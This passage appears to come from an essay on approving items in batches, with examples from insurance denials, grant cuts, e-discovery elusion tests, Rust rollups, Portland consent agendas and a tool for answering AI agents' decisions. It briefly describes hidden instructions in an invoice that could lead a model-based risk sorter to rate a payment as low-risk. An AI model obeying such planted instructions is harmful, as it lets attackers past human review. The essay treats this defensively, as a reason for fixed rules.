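Even so, Lean greatly reduces what people still have to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Someone checking whether Axiom proved the right theorem can concentrate on those lines, about 2 percent of the code, and let Lean check the rest.

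Unlike a sorter, Lean reduces what the approver has to read in every item, and other people can rerun the check. For simple record changes, a company could similarly have a program verify, for example, that a batch changed only phone numbers. The employee would then need to judge only whether the new numbers came from a reliable source.

Somebody still has to do the smaller task. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for the blogger's own computer, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

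### Who pays for an error that stays in the batch

| Batch | Who or what sorted | Who approved | Who could object | Who pays for a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's denials | A comparison of codes | Cigna's doctors | Patients, by appeal or lawsuit | Patients |
| Humanities grants | NEH and DOGE staff, keywords and ChatGPT | The NEH chairperson, by signing notices | Grantees, in court | Grantees |
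| Cannabis convictions | A search of state records | Prosecutors, by not objecting | Prosecutors | People whose records stay uncleared, or the public if a court clears the wrong one |
| Mathematics manuscripts | OpenAI, with Lean for some | OpenAI | Any mathematician with the time | Mathematicians who rely on the result, and OpenAI's reputation |

Cigna had the weakest financial reason to look for mistakes, because a wrongful denial saved it money if the patient didn't appeal. A patient who loses $300 will rarely hire a lawyer, so total losses can grow very large before anyone challenges the denials. If 5 percent of the 300,000 denials were wrong and the average bill was $300, patients would have lost $4.5 million in two months. Patients can try to combine their claims in a class action, but the California case shows how slow that is.

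Each humanities grantee had more to lose, and organisations such as the Modern Language Association could sue on their members' behalf. This probably explains why the grants case reached a judgment in a year. The officials who had approved the list were little affected. The grantees went without their funding in the meantime, and readers and museum visitors may have missed out on some of the work.

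In California, the incentives worked against the people the law was meant to help. Prosecutors had a right to object and might be blamed if the wrong conviction was cleared. Courts lost nothing by clearing convictions slowly, and people who still had a criminal record might not know they had grounds to complain. Bundling meant that nobody had to apply, so there were no applicants to notice if nothing happened.

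OpenAI corrected its first serious mistake within a day. It had published every manuscript under its own name, so anyone could look for errors, and any they found would embarrass the company. Neither Cigna's patients nor the grantees could inspect their batch. But publication may not fully explain the quick correction. Withdrawing three papers also costs a company very little, whereas an insurer that discovers 15,000 wrongful denials has to pay those claims.

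## How batch approval can be designed to expose exceptions

Cigna's software reportedly made it easy for doctors to deny claims without reading them. Other designers have tried to make the unusual items in a batch easier to see, or to limit the damage when someone misses one. A working tool shows that the design can be built, but not that its users catch more errors. *The Decision Packet* describes a tool for answering AI agents' questions but doesn't report how many errors its users caught.

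### Fourteen questions about broken links

In August 2026 a developer had an AI agent check their websites for broken links. The agent found several dozen and fixed the obvious ones, but 14 needed a decision, such as whether to redirect an old address or retire it. The agent asked about these one at a time in a chat and stopped work until it got each answer. The developer's alternative is the Decision Packet, a web page with one row for each decision.

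Each row describes the item, gives the agent's recommendation and reasons, and links to the evidence. It also explains what will happen if the person accepts the recommendation and if they don't. The options name outcomes, such as "Keep, with a named owner", and there is space for a note. When the person finishes, the page produces a single summary for the agent that lists any unanswered rows as undecided.

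The page marks the recommended option but never selects it in advance, so an untouched page contains no decisions. If the recommendations were preselected, a page returned unread would look like a full set of approvals.

The "Take all remaining" button requires confirmation, and the summary then labels the rows it covered as accepted in bulk. If the person later decides a row individually, its label disappears. This partly answers the complaint that no record shows how anyone judged an item, and an auditor could start with the bulk rows. But the label only records how a row was accepted, and a person can click through rows individually without paying attention. Anthropic's testers answered every prompt individually and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

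In September the developer added a check that ties each answer to the text the person saw. The software calculates a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the packet's rows, options, recommendations or stated consequences. If a person agrees to upgrade one service and the agent then changes the row to name another, the codes no longer match and the tool rejects the old answer. California's rule that a bill loses its consent status if amended on the floor has the same purpose.

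The digest doesn't cover web pages that a row links to, so the evidence can change after the decision unless someone keeps a copy. It also doesn't prove who answered.

### Two ways the packet went wrong

A three-row exercise by the developer shows the risk of a bulk button that also accepts rows hidden by a filter. One row is a routine upgrade, another is an upgrade to a payments service during a change freeze, and the third concerns an emergency switch for payments. The agent recommends all three. A user who filters for "Routine only" and confirms the bulk action would also approve the payments upgrade, and the only warning is a number that doesn't match the single row on the screen.

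The developer advises users to settle the exceptions first and then check how many rows remain, or to put the routine rows in a separate packet. The first precaution fails if the user forgets it. A button that accepted only the rows on the screen would be safer. Someone who forgot that a filter was on would then leave a few rows undecided, which does less harm than approving them unseen.

The other failure came later in August, with a packet of 15 rows about a research project on writing quality. The buttons and filters worked, but the rows were full of test codes and jargon from the session that had produced them. The developer, the intended reader, made none of the 15 decisions and said the packet read as if "written in some alien or machine language". After a rewrite in plain language, the developer decided all 15 in one sitting.

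One reader and one packet are weak evidence that plain language helps. The case is better evidence for leaving the answers blank, because 15 undecided rows made the problem obvious. With preselected answers, the same packet could have come back with 15 approvals. An employee less interested in the project might also have pressed the bulk button, which could have produced the same result.

The tool can now reject a packet that doesn't name its audience or state the consequences of each choice, but an agent can still fill both fields with jargon. The developer therefore suggests asking someone who hasn't seen the agent's chat to read a row and explain what each option would do. A reader could not have done this with the Vermilion school board's item about revisions to "District Policies 5112, 5112.05".

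### How lawyers check the pile nobody reads

In a large US lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for those it must hand over. Software picks out the documents that are likely to be relevant, people read those, and the rest are set aside. To estimate what the software missed, lawyers use an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the documents set aside. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a guide to one such program, defines the elusion rate as the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant. If the rate is too high, the lawyers should train the software further.

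Courts sometimes supervise elusion tests. In a patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan, the parties disputed whether the plaintiff had handed over all the relevant emails. According to the law firm Sidley, the court appointed a special master to oversee the dispute, and the resulting order required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. The plaintiff's own side reads the sample in such a test, so the party accused of leaving out documents also judges whether it did. A company would have the same problem if the employee who approved a batch also audited it.

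A low elusion rate can hide a serious failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, only 0.2 percent of the bundle (2 of 893) is harmful, but those 2 outputs are a fifth of all the harmful ones. The rate means little without the number of relevant documents, or harmful outputs, found elsewhere.

*There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, gives an example in which reviewers read 1,078 documents from a discard pile of about 100,000 and find 3 relevant ones. With 95 percent confidence, the whole pile contains between 60 and 810 relevant documents. If the lawyers have already found 4,000 relevant documents elsewhere, that is between 83 and 99 percent of the total.

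Even this can be too optimistic, because people also make mistakes with the documents they read. A relevant email that a reviewer wrongly rejected may not be in the discard pile, in which case sampling that pile won't find it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends also sampling the documents people have reviewed. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for another review program, describes both kinds of test and recommends the broader one, which takes roughly the same effort near the end of some reviews. In the 1,000-output example, an audit of the bundle alone could uncover the 1.9 harmful outputs missed there but not the 0.8 missed in separate review.

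### How large an audit sample must be

Suppose a company draws n outputs at random from the bundle of 893, and an auditor recognizes any harmful one among them. The chance that the sample contains neither of the 2 harmful outputs is

(893 − n)(892 − n) / (893 × 892).

An audit that samples 50 outputs has only about an 11 percent chance of finding at least one harmful output. A sample of 100 raises the chance to 21 percent. To reach 95 percent, the auditor must check about 690 outputs, more than three-quarters of the bundle, which uses up most of the time that bundling was supposed to save.

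A clean sample also doesn't rule out a larger problem. If the bundle contained 50 harmful outputs instead of 2, a sample of 50 would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

Audits become more useful when a company adds up their results. A company that checks 50 outputs from each of 20 such batches should expect to find about 2 harmful ones if the sorter's sensitivity is 80 percent, and about 9 if it is 20 percent, as in the version where harmful outputs look ordinary. Chance will rarely make one of these results look like the other, so 1,000 checks could correct the company's mistaken belief that its sorter flags nearly every harmful output.

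The audit is much less useful to any particular victim. A fraudulent bank account in the bundle has a 5.6 percent chance of being in the sample of 50, and the company will probably pay the fraudster long before it has results from 20 batches.

Small samples work best when harm is common, as with the four retainage reductions that Broward County's grand jury checked.

A company can also check some kinds of output more heavily. If 60 of the 893 outputs involve payments, an auditor could read all 60 and then sample the rest at random. But if a simple rule can pick out those 60, the company could have kept them out of the bundle. The auditor still needs the random sample to find kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in the rule.

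### Rust's bundles of reviewed changes

The Rust programming language project tests every proposed change together with the existing code before adding it to the main version. One round of tests takes about three and a half hours, so testing changes one at a time would allow only about seven a day. To handle more, the project combines several low-risk changes in a "rollup" and tests and merges them together, as its *Rollup Procedure* explains.

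By then, someone has already read each change. *Review policies*, an older copy of the project's rules, requires approval from at least one person who knows the code in question, and normally a new review if an edit after approval alters what the change does. Rollups therefore save computer time but not reviewers' attention. Rust's experience shows how to handle exceptions within a bundle, but not whether it is safe to approve 36 unread record changes.

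Each change is rated "always", "maybe", "iffy" or "never". The procedure's suggested mix for a newcomer's rollup is five changes rated "always", four "maybe" and one "iffy". More experienced people can include about 20 changes. The person assembling the rollup can give a change a more cautious rating. According to the procedure, contributors often forget to mark a change "never". Some labels, such as one for changes that still need a formal decision, stop the merging software from accepting a reviewer's approval.

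If a rollup fails its tests, the person who assembled it uses the logs to find the change responsible, withdraws that change's approval and rebuilds the rollup without it so that the other changes can go ahead. This works because the tests can detect a fault that the reviewers missed. If a bundle of record changes contained a fraudulent bank account, no test would fail, so the company would need its own check, such as phoning the supplier on a number it already had.

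The Rust Project's merge settings treat any test run shorter than ten minutes as a failure, presumably because the tests didn't run properly. A company could similarly flag a batch of 36 approvals made in five seconds. In the laboratory, making people respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets, so flags might not make reviewers read any better, but an auditor could use them to decide which batches to check first.

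Turon (2018) found that rollups shortened the average wait for a change but often lengthened the longest wait, because small changes went ahead of others and rollups usually failed their first couple of attempts. In *Putting bors on a PIP*, a discussion on Rust's forum, a participant complained that rollups delayed the large or risky changes, which were likely to affect users most. Under the current procedure, people should include the oldest change rated "maybe" where they can and leave some test runs for changes that can't go in a rollup. An office could have the same problem if employees cleared the 36 easy record changes every morning and left the 4 difficult ones for later.

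### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria for the list | The sorter treats a risky kind of item as routine | Some harmless items need separate handling |
| A sorter independent of the author | One misunderstanding affects both the item and its label | Simple rules raise many false alarms |
| Free removal | Someone sees a problem but can't easily stop the item | People pull items that then pass unchanged |
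| Smaller batches | Long lists make items hard to spot and faults hard to trace | More interruptions |
| Delayed or reversible effect | Someone finds the error only after approval | Legitimate changes wait |

Portland, Oregon, has considered or adopted several of these. Its code keeps only land use appeals, land use matters that need a hearing, and budget increases off the consent agenda, according to the City of Portland's *Chapter 3.02 Council Organization and Procedure*. The council president's office decides which other items go on it. In 2025 two councilors proposed written criteria for those decisions. The City of Portland's *Outline decision-making criteria for the designation of Council meeting items* would place appointments to city boards, routine administrative items, and items approved by every member of a committee on the consent agenda. The criteria would not be binding, and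 the president could still add other items. A committee discussed the proposal that October but postponed a decision, according to the City of Portland's *October 20, 2025 Governance Committee Agenda*.

A meeting three months earlier suggests that one of these criteria, which would have made appointments consent items as a rule, was doubtful. The City of Portland's *July 16-17, 2025 Council Agenda (Special and Regular Meeting)* (2025) shows that the consent agenda for July 16 had ten items and that people pulled eight of them. Six of the eight were appointments that people had asked to discuss. The council approved five of those with no votes against and sent the sixth back to the mayor's office. The other two items, which concerned city land, went to the finance committee. Written criteria let everyone know what to expect on a consent agenda, but they can be wrong about what is routine.

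The same meeting shows the drawback and the benefit of letting anyone remove an item from the list. The City of Portland's *3.02.030 Council Actions* allows any councilor or member of the public to do this at any time before the vote, and the council then considers the item separately at the same meeting. Five of the eight discussions in July changed nothing, but the other three stopped an item from passing that evening. On December 2, 2026, people pulled only one item, and the consent part of the meeting took two minutes, according to Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026).

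Small differences in procedure can affect whether a problem item gets removed. *111.131 Consent Agenda*, a local code published by American Legal Publishing, lets any council member remove an item for any reason, with no discussion of the request. Another code from the same publisher requires written notice to the clerk before the meeting, so a member who spots a problem during the meeting is too late. In approval software, pulling an item should take one click and let the rest of the batch proceed. That helps only the employee, but the supplier whose bank details are about to change would also need the notice that Ohio's courts expect a public body to give.

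To make the sorter independent, AWS recommends fixed rules instead of a model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice could cause such a model to rate the payment as low-risk. The rules can combine the type of action with signals such as the time of day or a sudden rise in requests. A model can also rate the risk, but the rules determine the final rating.

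In the example of the 40 record changes, a rule that sets aside every change of bank details would catch the fraudulent account, even if it looked ordinary. A rule that sets aside every merge would catch the mistaken merge of two customers with the same name, but it would also set aside the correct merges, giving reviewers more to read carefully.

Smaller batches make faults easier to isolate. If each change in a Rust rollup had a 2 percent chance of failing the tests, a rollup of 10 would fail 18 percent of the time and one of 20 would fail 33 percent. Attention is a weaker reason to keep batches small, because the mammogram readers found cancers at about the same rate throughout a batch, so smaller batches may not improve it much. Very small batches also bring back the interruptions that bundling was meant to reduce. The Decision Packet normally requires at least five rows, and its developer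 suggests that an ordinary conversation may be enough for three simple questions. For record changes, dividing a list by type may help more, because a wrong merge is easier to notice among six merges than among 30 phone numbers.

Delaying when a decision takes effect lets people act on what they learn after the vote. Most ordinary ordinances in Portland take effect 30 days after the council passes them. During the first ten days, any three councilors can object in writing, and the council repeals the ordinance if at least seven members uphold the objection. But resolutions and accepted reports normally take effect at once, so none of the July appointments had this protection.

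A company could wait a week before sending money to a new bank account and write to the supplier at its old address in the meantime. Honest suppliers would sometimes be paid late. The delay is useful only if someone checks for errors during it, so it makes sense to draw the audit sample that week, while the company can still stop any bad payments the auditor finds.

Being able to undo a change is an easier form of protection. According to the Rust Project's *PR lifecycle*, maintainers can reverse a faulty change, or may just disable the part that causes the problem if the change is too large to remove easily. But an email that has already reached a customer can't be undone.

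AWS recommends blocking high-risk actions if no reviewer responds in time, whereas a consent agenda lets an item pass if no one objects. Blocking stops the work whenever the reviewer is away, so AWS also advises naming a second reviewer.
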